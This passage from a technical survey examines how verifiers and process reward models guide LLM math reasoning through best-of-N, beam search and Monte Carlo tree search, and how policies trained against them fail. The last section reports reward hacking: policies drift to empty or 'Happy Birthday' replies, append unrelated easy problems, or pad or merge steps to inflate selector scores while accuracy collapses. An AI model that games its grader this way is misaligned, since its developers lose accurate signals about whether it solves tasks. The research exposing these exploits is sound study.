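| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 15 |

The corrected budgets kept most of the gain with between a third and three quarters fewer answers. On AIME, however, they used at least 91% of the maximum for every policy. Using most of the budget is right when the estimated chance of success is low and the developer wants to keep trying, but the same estimate could be a reason to return no answer or use a stronger policy.

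The paper also proves that if the budget is set from a lower quantile, the chance of success is at least C, reduced by a small allowance in case that quantile is too high. The proof assumes an unlimited budget, a perfect selector and test problems drawn the same way as the calibration problems. Unfamiliar problems break the last assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, where a developer would want it most.

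### When wrong scores do no harm

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores within a problem, so inflated scores don't necessarily hurt it. The Qwen selector more than doubled Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on MATH500 even though it greatly overestimated the model's chances of being right. But correcting the probabilities doesn't fix a bad ranking. With ReasonEval-7B, choosing among 64 answers lowered R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 75.6% to 62.8%. Using the corrected probabilities to set the number of answers brought it back up to 70.2%, but only because the selector had fewer answers to choose from.

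A weighted vote depends on the sizes of the scores. If one solution gives the answer 34 and scores 0.8, and two solutions give 42 and score 0.5 each, 42 wins by 1.0 to 0.8. If the developer squares the scores, 34 wins by 0.64 to 0.50, although the ranking of the individual solutions hasn't changed.

Abstention also depends on the size of the scores. A system that returns an answer only when the selector scores it above 0.5 will return many wrong answers if the selector gives 0.7 to answers that are right 10% of the time.

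Comparing partial answers of different lengths is risky for a similar reason. A selector that judges steps may give 0.9 to a sound opening line whose true chance of success is 0.2, and 0.8 to a nearly finished solution whose chance is 0.7. A search that compares these scores will choose the opening line. This can happen even if the selector ranks openings correctly against other openings and late steps correctly against other late steps.

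### Do selectors still recognise good answers to hard problems?

Results on *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the error-finding test described earlier, suggest that many selectors get worse as problems get harder. Its 3,400 solutions come from twelve policies, and its problems range from GSM8K, through MATH, to two Olympiad-level sets. The table gives F1 scores, which combine accuracy on sound and flawed solutions.

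| Selector | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen, trained on human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted to find errors | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) gives the figures for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which the Qwen team released later. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a more recent comparison, found that this model still had the best overall result and attributes that to its large amount of step-level training data.

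Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor results of selectors trained on continuations to the unreliable labels described earlier, which they expect to be worse on hard problems. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% of those for GSM8K and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH contained a wrong step. The first three expert annotators agreed on 67% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones, so less reliable expert labels may explain some of the selectors' decline on harder sets. But o1-mini lost only 11 points between the easiest and hardest sets, while Skywork's selector lost 50.

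Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) report more encouraging results in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained policies and selectors on levels 1 to 3 of MATH and tested them on all five levels. Weighting votes by the selector's scores beat ordinary majority voting, and the advantage was larger on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier problems. Best-of-N did less well than weighted voting, possibly because a few wrong answers received very high scores.

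The same pattern appeared in programming. Sun and colleagues trained a selector only on introductory problems and had it choose among 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model. With the selector, the model solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, up from 3.3% with a single program. It also solved three of 100 competition problems, up from none, but that gain is too small to be strong evidence.

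Using the selector's scores as rewards helped less on hard problems. With human step labels, the best training run raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on levels 4 and 5, or about seven more problems out of roughly 260.

These results are compatible with those on ProcessBench because ProcessBench requires a selector to judge each solution alone, against a fixed cut-off, whereas in a vote it only has to score right answers higher on average than wrong answers to the same problem. Suppose that, on Olympiad problems, a selector gives sound solutions 0.95 and flawed ones 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would pass every flawed solution and have an F1 of zero, yet best-of-N would pick a sound solution every time. For the Skywork selectors, Zheng and colleagues used the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K, so miscalibration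 could explain part of those selectors' steep decline. Choosing a new cut-off for each set would show how large that part is.

Sun and colleagues' test was also milder because its hard problems came from the same collection as the easy ones, and the policies had learned to write solutions in the style the selector was trained on. Yu and colleagues, who studied selectors in tree search, found more serious failures on harder and unfamiliar problems.

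Park and colleagues' AIME tests combine harder problems with unfamiliar policies. When the Qwen selector chose among 64 answers, R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 26.7%, a gain of seven or eight problems out of 60, even though the selector's ECE for that policy was 0.51. Llama-3.2-1B gained nothing, probably because it produced almost no correct answers to choose from.

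## How do scoring errors add up in a tree search?

A tree search uses the selector's scores at every step, so each step is another chance to lose the correct answer. Best-of-N takes that risk only once, because the selector scores finished answers. Scoring errors do more harm in beam search than in Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to a neglected branch but may generate far more text to do so.

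### One beam search, step by step

The right answer to the earlier cable problem is 34 dollars. Suppose a beam search starts with four opening steps, keeps the two with the highest scores and generates two continuations of each, so it always has four partial answers to rank. The scores in the table are invented.

| Opening step | Sound? | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bundle costs 10 × 0.8 = 8 dollars | No | 0.85 | Yes |
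| With 20% off, the three services cost 24 dollars | No | 0.75 | Yes |
| Hulu and Disney Plus cost 20 dollars before the discount | Yes | 0.70 | No |
| The discount is 20 dollars | No | 0.30 | No |

The first opening leads to a saving of 42 dollars and the second to a saving of 36. The selector might have scored a finished answer of 34 at 0.99, but the search can now reach 34 only if the policy corrects a mistake in one of the surviving lines. A gap of 0.05 between the scores of two opening steps decided the outcome. If the policy had finished all four answers first, best-of-4 would have returned 34.

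### How small errors multiply

Suppose there is one correct line, and at each step the search has a 95% chance of keeping it if it has survived so far. The line survives 10 steps 60% of the time (0.95^10) and 20 steps 36% of the time. For the line to survive 20 steps 90% of the time, the search would need a 99.5% chance of keeping it at each step.

This calculation assumes that the chance of keeping the correct line at each step is the same for every problem, but a selector that misjudges one step of a problem will often misjudge others. Suppose the chance is 0.99 on nine problems in ten and 0.59 on the tenth, which still averages 0.95. The correct line now survives 20 steps on 74% of problems instead of 36%, but it almost never survives on the hardest tenth. Running the search again also helps less. Ten runs would keep the correct line at least once on only 90% of problems, compared with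 99% if the errors were independent.

Correlated errors can also hurt the search within a single step. Suppose three partial answers are correct and the search keeps each with probability 0.6. If the errors are independent, the search removes all three about 6% of the time. If the selector always keeps or removes the three together, perhaps because they use the same unusual method, it removes them all 40% of the time.

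Errors can build up even when a search samples steps in proportion to their scores instead of keeping only the highest. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with texts made of the letters a, b and c, where any text without a c is acceptable. The selector's scores are perfect except that partial texts ending in a score slightly too high. If they score 20% too high, the search chooses a over b 54.5% of the time. A text of 100 letters then has about 55 a's instead of 50, which is still fairly ordinary. A text of 1,000 letters has about 545 instead of 500, almost three standard deviations too many. The texts are all still acceptable, but they are less varied. A search that always took the highest-scoring step would write only a's.

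### Maximising and averaging

In best-of-N, a larger pool is more likely to contain an overrated candidate. Beam search has this weakness at every step, and it also lets one overrated partial answer crowd out the others. Suppose a search keeps eight partial answers and writes eight continuations of each. If the selector overrates the method used in one partial answer, its eight continuations will probably use the same method and may outscore the other 56. If they do, they fill all eight places in a single step, and if the reasoning they share is wrong, the search has no alternatives left.

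Monte Carlo tree search scores a branch by an average. In the standard version, which Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, set out, a round that passes through a branch and ends with a score R changes the branch's average Q to

(n·Q + R) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of earlier visits. At each fork, the search takes the branch with the highest value of

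Q + c · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the fork and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has seldom visited.

Suppose half of the answers that follow from opening A are right, but only 20% of those from opening B. The selector scores right answers 0.8 and most wrong ones 0.3, but 4% of the answers from B are wrong and score 0.99. If the search ranks each opening by its highest-scoring answer, B wins as soon as one of these overrated answers turns up. The chance of this is 34% with 10 answers from B and 98% with 100. If the search compares average scores instead, A wins by 0.55 to 0.43, and more answers make that result more certain. The exploration bonus still sends some rounds to B. After 80 visits to A and 20 to B, with c = 1, the average plus the bonus is 0.79 for A and 0.91 for B, so the next round goes to B.

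Averaging doesn't help if the selector overrates most of the answers in a branch. If B's wrong answers all scored 0.6, its average would be 0.64 and B would win. Averaging also undervalues an opening when only a few of its continuations lead to a right answer. If 5% of the answers from an opening are right, its average is 0.325, while an opening that yields only wrong answers averages 0.3. The search would need dozens of answers from each to tell the two apart reliably.

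### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Game researchers had found decades earlier that more search can produce worse decisions. In a minimax search, a program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and estimates the value of each position it reaches. It then works back to the current move, assuming each player always takes the option that looks best for them. Chess programs play better when they look further ahead, but in 1980 Nau described an infinite class of game trees in which doing so makes the choice of move more and more random.

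*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) showed that this effect, called lookahead pathology, also occurs in a game that Judea Pearl had devised for a different purpose. The board is a grid of randomly placed 1s and 0s. One player cuts it vertically into equal parts and keeps one, then the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If that square is a 1, the player who moved last wins. The obvious way to estimate a position's value is to count its 1s. This estimate becomes much more accurate near the end of the game, yet searching deeper could still make decisions worse.

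*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compared Pearl's game with a variant in which positions reached from the same point tend to be similar in strength. Nau simulated 3,200 games for each setting and measured how often the search preferred a winning move to a losing one, counting ties as half. The table gives results for decisions made seven moves before the end.

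| Moves looked ahead | Pearl's game, 2 options per move | Pearl's game, 5 options | Variant with similar neighbours, 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game with five options per move, looking further ahead made the program's choices almost random, until it could look far enough to identify every forced win.

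Nau's theorem suggests why. Suppose each move has five options and the estimate gives its highest possible value to 30% of positions, independently of their neighbours. On the program's turn, a position gets the highest value if any of the five options has it, which happens 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). On the opponent's turn, all five must have it, which happens 40% of the time (0.83^5). Going back another two moves raises the share to 66%, and two more raise it to 98%. Almost every option then has the same value, so the program has to choose among them at random.

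Pathology is therefore more likely when there are many options per move and the values of neighbouring positions are largely unrelated, although Nau had also found it in 1982 in longer games with only two options per move. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Lustrek and colleagues, 2010) added a third factor, an estimate with few distinct values. It also reported pathology in some situations in chess endgames, kalah (a board game) and the 8-puzzle (a sliding-tile puzzle).

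Pearl identified another condition. In his model, looking ahead makes decisions worse unless the error of the estimate falls by more than half with each further move. The pathology disappears if the game can end early, because the program then meets some positions whose values it knows exactly. Abramson (2013) tested this idea in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, which dates from 1985. Abramson changed the estimate in Pearl's game to recognise some forced wins, such as a complete row of 1s. The new estimate was not pathological in any of the settings where the plain count had been.

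A language model's search has no opponent, so single-player problems are a closer comparison. *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Bulitko et al., 2003) showed that looking further ahead can hurt there too, even when the estimate never exaggerates the remaining distance to the goal. Researchers later disagreed about how to prevent this. According to *Thinking Too Much*, a study of route-finding, one researcher showed that such optimistic estimates prevent it, while two others found that pessimistic estimates do.

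Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem either. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that Monte Carlo tree search can be pathological even with perfect estimates, in two-player games where only one move preserves a win. Their proof requires a very large exploration bonus (c must be at least 330 for a search of 100 positions), which makes the search visit good and bad branches almost equally, so their averages converge. They also found pathology in experiments on a range of these artificial games.

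It's unclear which of these conditions hold for worked solutions. A policy can write a huge number of different next steps, which makes pathology more likely. But partial answers that share most of their text probably have similar chances of success, which makes it less likely.

### Guided search compared with repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues tested guided search on mathematical problems. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter policies, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and guided their beam searches with either a value model or a process reward model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels. The policy generated eight continuations of each partial answer that the search kept. They compared this method with repeated sampling, in which the policy generates complete answers independently, and measured coverage when both methods returned the same number of answers.

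Guided search beat repeated sampling when each method returned one answer. On GSM8K, guided search with the process reward model then led by over 20 points, but repeated sampling had overtaken it by the time each returned 16 answers, and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search guided by the value model had fallen behind by the time each method returned 4 answers, and at 32 answers guided search trailed by about 20 points with the value model and almost 30 with the process reward model.

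The table shows the difference, in percentage points, at each difficulty level for the DeepSeekMath policy. A positive number means guided search had higher coverage. "Unseen" means the researchers left that level out of the training data.

| Selector and answers returned | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4, unseen | Level 5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
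| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

The losses at 32 answers were much larger on hard problems than on easy ones. The evidence that losses are also larger on unfamiliar problems is weaker. Leaving a level out of training increased the value model's loss by 6.5 points on level 4 and 8.9 on level 5, but the process reward model's by only 2.3 and 1.3. Leaving out a level also changed the policy's training, so the selector may not be responsible for the whole difference.

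With one answer per problem, guided search helped most on problems of medium difficulty. Yu and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier study by Snell, Lee and colleagues, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). A selector can help little when most answers are already right or when there are almost no right answers to find.

The search wrote roughly eight times as much text for each answer it returned, so comparing methods at the same number of answers doesn't equalize computation. At one answer, the search beat a single sample, but a vote over eight samples would have used about as much text and been harder to beat. At 32 answers, guided search lost even though it wrote far more text.

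These results are for coverage, which equals accuracy when a method returns one answer. When it returns 32, a selector still has to choose one. A selector that discards correct partial answers may also overlook a correct finished answer, so repeated sampling's lead in final accuracy could be much smaller than its lead in coverage. Yu and colleagues point out that coverage also equals accuracy where an exact check is available, as in theorem proving and some programming tasks.

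### Why the guided searches failed

Yu and colleagues attributed 77% to 89% of failed searches to the selector, because at some step it had discarded every partial answer that could still succeed. In these searches, the value model chose which 8 of 64 partial answers to keep at each step. The selector's share of failures was highest on GSM8K (84% to 89%) and lowest on MATH (77% to 80%). Selector failures were most common where few of the 64 candidates could succeed.

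The figures may make the selector look worse than it is on very hard problems. For MATH, the researchers counted a partial answer as able to succeed if any of 16 sampled continuations reached the right result. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally poor, and each continuation has a 1% chance of success. On average, nine or ten candidates will pass by luck. There is a 28% chance (0.99^128) that all eight candidates the search keeps will fail, and this counts as the selector's mistake even though no other choice would have been better.

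A separate test of the first step gives stronger evidence against the selectors. The researchers generated up to 256 candidates, so more problems had at least one opening that could succeed. But the rate at which the selectors kept such an opening rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. In full searches that kept eight partial answers, generating more candidates at each step didn't raise coverage and sometimes lowered it.

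### Guided search compared with best-of-8

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured the accuracy of each method's final answer. They used a single policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model, on 23 sets of problems. The table gives average accuracy and the amount of text generated relative to best-of-8.

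| Method | Accuracy | Text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by last step score | 72.7% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% | 1.0 |
| Greedy search, best of 6 next steps | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Greedy search, best of 20 next steps | 71.2% | 2.3 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |

The coverage of the eight samples was 79.8%, so best-of-8 also left many correct answers unchosen.

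Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search weren't significantly worse than best-of-8, but they used much more compute. The average for Monte Carlo tree search depends heavily on one benchmark, MMLU-STEM, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that benchmark, the averages are nearly equal, at 73.0% for Monte Carlo tree search and 72.6% for best-of-8, though Monte Carlo tree search used eleven times as much compute.

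Greedy best-first search did badly for a different reason. At each step, it extends the highest-scoring partial answer in the whole tree. Since early steps can score higher than nearly finished solutions, the search can keep returning to early steps instead of completing a solution. It reached a finished answer in only 52.7% of cases. A version that favoured longer partial answers did little better, with 48.1% accuracy.

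Finding steps with higher scores didn't help. Choosing from 20 next steps was no better than choosing from 6. The researchers also designed a search that keeps sampling next steps as long as the expected gain in score exceeds a fixed cost:

E[max(0, f − m)] > c

Here f is the score of another sample, m is the best score so far and c is the cost. A version that raised the cost during the search reached 71.4%.

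### What the early scores can reveal

Cinquin and colleagues found that step scores were less reliable further from the end of a solution. Near the final step, their correlation with the correctness of the answer was about 0.5, but ten steps earlier it was about 0.37. Within about 30 steps of the end, the correlation was also lower on unfamiliar problem sets than on GSM8K and MATH, which the selector was trained on. At about 30 steps, it was low on both.

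Part of this decline would occur even with a perfect selector. Let V be the true chance that a partial answer will succeed, and let Y be 1 if the finished answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of Y among partial answers with a given V is V itself, so the covariance of V and Y equals the variance of V. Their correlation is therefore

SD(V) / SD(Y)

where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose half of all answers turn out right, so SD(Y) is 0.5. If early partial answers have chances of 0.3 or 0.7 in equal numbers, SD(V) is 0.2 and the correlation is 0.4. Later the chances might be 0.1 or 0.9, giving 0.8. At the end every chance is 0 or 1, and the correlation is 1.

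A fall in correlation from 0.5 to 0.37 is therefore weak evidence that the selector judges early steps worse than late ones. The correlation of 0.5 near the end is more worrying, because a perfect selector's would be close to 1 there. A fair test of early scores would compare them with success rates measured from many continuations of each partial answer.

Early scores are less useful for a search, whatever the cause. When most openings have similar chances of success, even a good selector has little basis for choosing between them, and a search that keeps only a few may discard ones that would have succeeded.

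### Where guided search helps

The strongest evidence for guided search in Cinquin and colleagues' tests comes from the hardest problems, 60 from AIME 2024 and 2025. Best-of-8 solved 9 of them, beam search with cumulative scores solved 14 and Monte Carlo tree search solved 15. At least one of the eight samples was correct on only 13 problems, so even a perfect selector choosing among those samples would have solved fewer than either search. The numbers are small, and the searches generated more text, but the result shows why developers keep trying guided search. A search can build on a promising start, whereas best-of-N fails if no complete sample is correct.

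*Leveraging Constrained Monte Carlo Tree Search to Generate Reliable Long Chain-of-Thought* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer gain. Its search chooses each step from a list of prompts that tell the policy to understand the problem, plan, reflect, write code or summarise, then takes a vote among the answers from several rounds. Across nine sets of problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 78.9% with one answer and 83.3% with a majority vote. With the search, it averaged 83.9% when fixed rules on the order of steps guided the choices and 87.1% when a process reward model did. A 72-billion-parameter model scored 85.4% with one answer.

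Much of that gain came from the process reward model, since the search with fixed rules barely beat voting. The prompts to reflect and to check results with code may also have helped. The final vote kept a single overrated answer from deciding the result, as it can in a search that returns its top-scoring answer.

The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists two 2024 results that favour tree search. LE-MCTS, which combines several language models in one tree search, did better than single models and simpler combinations. ReST-MCTS, which uses tree search to produce training data for both the policy and the selector, beat best-of-N, though the extra training may explain some of the advantage. Guided search also remains a standard test for new selectors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compares selectors in a beam search that keeps four partial answers,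 but comparing selectors within one search doesn't show that the search is better than sampling.

### Making the search more forgiving

The simplest remedy is to keep more partial answers at each step. If doubling the number cuts the chance of losing the correct line from 5% to 2.5% per step, the line survives 20 steps 60% of the time instead of 36%. In Yu and colleagues' test of the first step, wider beams brought the selectors closer to perfect selection, but a large gap remained even when they kept 16 openings. Wider beams also take more computation, and a beam wide enough to discard nothing loses the advantage of searching.

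Yu and colleagues also tried keeping partial answers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/T). The temperature T controls how much the scores matter. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often a step kept at least one partial answer that could still succeed. The last row is for a second remedy, which finishes each partial answer once and uses the value model's score for the finished answer in place of the partial answer's score.

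| Remedy | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, unseen | Level 5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, T = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random, T = 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random, T = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Score of a finished answer | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

At T = 10, the choice is almost entirely random. The value model estimates a probability, so its scores should run from about 0 to 1, and a candidate scored 1 is only about 10% more likely to be picked than one scored 0. On every set, this near-random choice still beat taking the eight highest-scoring candidates, which counts strongly against the value model.

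Random choice could pass this test easily, however, because a step passed if it kept at least one partial answer that could succeed. If 13 of 64 candidates can succeed, picking eight at random keeps at least one of them 86% of the time, but fewer than two on average. A good selector would fill all eight places with candidates that can succeed. The researchers measured these gains at each step, not in final answers, so choosing at random might still perform worse over a whole search.

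Random choice probably helps in part because it keeps more varied partial answers. A developer could also get variety by splitting one beam of eight into four separate beams of two, so that an overrated opening can fill only one of them. Suppose each small beam starts with a correct line and keeps it with probability 0.92 per step, compared with 0.95 for the large beam. Over 20 steps, the large beam keeps the line 36% of the time and each small beam keeps it 19% of the time. If the small beams' errors are independent, at least one of the four keeps the line 57% of the time. If all four make the same errors, that figure is only 19%, and the single large beam is better.

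Scoring only finished answers avoids the problem that early steps reveal little. Monte Carlo tree search did this in Cinquin and colleagues' tests and had the best average rank among the tree searches. But for a ten-step solution, completing each partial answer before ranking it takes about five and a half times as much text as writing only the next step. The selector can also score finished answers incorrectly, as the gap between best-of-8's accuracy and its coverage shows.

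Backtracking lets a search undo its mistakes. Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, moves through the tree at random, either adding a step or erasing the last one, with probabilities that depend on the policy and the selector's scores. Erasing is useful when a mistake shows up only later. In one of their examples, the score always lags a step behind, so it can't help choose the next step but does show whether the previous one was good.

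For a broad class of scoring errors, VGB's accuracy provably doesn't get worse as answers get longer. In experiments, it did better than simpler sampling methods at writing test cases for Python programs and correctly nested brackets. Errors in the scores of partial answers mainly affect how long VGB takes, but the scores of finished answers still determine which ones it favours.

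## What does a model learn when it is trained against a fixed selector?

A model trained against a fixed selector learns to write whatever the selector scores highly. Its answers usually improve at first. But if something easier than solving the problem also scores well, such as padding or an empty reply, further training makes that output more common, and accuracy can fall while the score keeps rising.

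### How training makes a rare error common

Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, so an overrated kind of answer that makes up 1% of the samples will stay at 1%. Training changes the policy, so it can change that share. In the earlier example, 1% of the answers were traps, which the selector scored above every correct answer. Suppose correct answers score 0.9, ordinary wrong ones 0.2 and traps 1. Each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by e^score, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

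| Rounds of training | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 88.9% | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 0.2% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 80.2% | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| 34 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| 60 | 6.9% | 0.0% | 93.1% |

The early rounds mostly replace ordinary wrong answers with correct ones, because the gap between their scores is large. Traps score only 0.1 more than correct answers, so they spread slowly but continually. Between rounds 10 and 60, the average score rises from 0.91 to 0.99 while accuracy falls from 92% to 7%.

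The size of the score gap between traps and correct answers affects training but not best-of-N. If traps scored 0.91 instead of 1, best-of-N would choose them just as often, but in training they would take about 340 rounds instead of 34 to become as common as correct answers.

### What each scoring rule rewards

With a process reward model, the exploit depends on how the developer turns step scores into a reward. The table compares four invented solutions.

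| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong step | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| The same, with the mistake fixed | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Six empty steps | 0.8 each | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Twelve empty steps | 0.8 each | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under the sum, six empty steps score higher than the correct solution, and twelve score higher still. The minimum and the average rank the correct solution first. However, all three rules rank empty steps above the solution with a mistake, so a policy that can't fix the mistake can still raise its score by writing empty steps instead.

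The policy can also exploit the average by adding trivial steps. If it adds six steps that each score 1, the flawed solution's average rises from 0.7 to 0.88, though its minimum stays at 0.1.

Reinforcement learning also requires a rule for assigning credit to each step. The usual method credits a step with its own score plus all later ones. For the flawed solution, this gives the four steps 2.8, 1.9, 1.0 and 0.9, so the wrong third step gets more credit than the sound fourth one. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "min-form" rule, which gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score, and gives later steps zero. The credits become 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.

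In practice they use a smooth version, which multiplies each score rᵢ by the weight

e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σ e^(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the results as usual. A small T gives almost all the weight to the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value they used, the flawed solution's total is 0.101.

### Sum and minimum in training

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter selector on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then used it to train policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the sum of the selector's step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

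One solution from their training shows the cause. It had three planning steps followed by six working steps, some of which were wrong. The selector could give negative scores. When credit was calculated as a sum, the first planning step received 2.54, while every step from the fourth onwards received negative credit. Training therefore made the policy plan more and solve less, until it only planned. When credit was calculated with a smooth minimum, all nine steps received negative credit, and the first wrong step received the lowest.

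The minimum kept training stable for over 200 steps and raised average accuracy to 49.3%, about the same as training with an exact check of the final answer (48.3%). Runs that used the selector needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. But at step 270, the selector's score rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every experiment that relied on the selector alone.

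By then the policy was writing replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The selector scores a solution's steps from left to right, with no information about whether another step will follow, so a polite opening can score well. When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, a reply with only that opening beats any real attempt that contains a weaker step. Tiwari and colleagues' policy exploited much the same weakness by repeating one empty sentence.

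Such replies must be extremely rare in an untrained policy, but training draws very many samples. Each step of these runs used eight answers to each of 64 problems, which adds up to about 138,000 answers by step 270. Even if the policy hadn't changed, a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have turned up about 14 times.

### Three exploits of one selector

Policies can exploit generative selectors too. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained 14-billion-parameter selectors without using known answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each training solution 16 times, and a majority vote labelled each step correct or incorrect. The researchers then used the selectors to train a 7-billion-parameter policy under several reward rules, which led to three different exploits.

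The simplest reward was the selector's final verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The policy learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. The selector judged the added problem and gave full marks. With selectors that judged every step of a solution, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy dropped to nearly zero. With a selector that gave only a final verdict, a similar collapse happened at about training step 400.

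**Inflating the number of steps.** Another reward combined the verdict y with the share of steps marked correct:

reward = 0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · y

A failed solution with one wrong step in five scores 0.32, but splitting the work so that only one step in twenty is wrong raises the score to 0.38. The training method compares 16 answers to the same problem and divides each answer's lead over the average by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 get the same verdict, they differ only in their share of correct steps, so even a small lead can have a large effect. The policy's solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270, with simple additions spread over several steps.

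**Merging everything into one step.** A third rule gave each correct step 1/K and each wrong step −1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution. It then subtracted the average over all steps of all solutions, divided by the standard deviation, and credited each step with its own result plus those of later steps. Suppose there are two correct solutions, one with four steps and one with a single long step. The four steps earn 0.25 each and the single step earns 1, so each solution totals 1. But the average over the five steps is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so after the adjustment the first step of the four-step solution gets a credit of −2 and the single step gets +2. With this rule, the policy learned to put whole solutions into one step.

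Cheng and colleagues found the same exploit when they subtracted an average once per step, because this penalized solutions with more steps more heavily. Subtracting it for each token instead, scaled by the maximum answer length, removed the advantage of having fewer steps.

Rahman and colleagues stopped the appending with a format check that set the reward to zero unless the solution had exactly one marked answer and nothing after it. With this check and the simple verdict as the reward, their best selector raised the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for an exact check of the final answer. The lead on each of the two AIME sets was only one problem out of 30. But when the researchers averaged 16 attempts per problem, the selector still led on all six benchmarks, by about 3.7 points overall.

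This is good evidence that a policy can learn a lot from a fixed selector once the developer has closed the obvious loopholes, but others may remain. The format check covers only the form of an answer, so it wouldn't stop a policy from writing a well-formed wrong solution that the selector overrates.

### Can tests before training identify a vulnerable selector?

Best-of-N results do not always show which selector will remain reliable in training. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared two selectors built from the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same solutions. One learned from human labels for each step. The other learned without labels, from the probabilities the original language model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step as it judged several solutions together. When choosing among eight answers, the selector trained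 on human labels averaged 60.0% accuracy and the other averaged 60.1%.

The two selectors had very different effects on training, although both were used with the min-form rule. With the human-labelled selector, training collapsed in under 50 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for a 1.5-billion-parameter version. With the unlabelled selector, both policies finished training with no sign of reward hacking, and the smaller one averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, about four points more than with an exact check.

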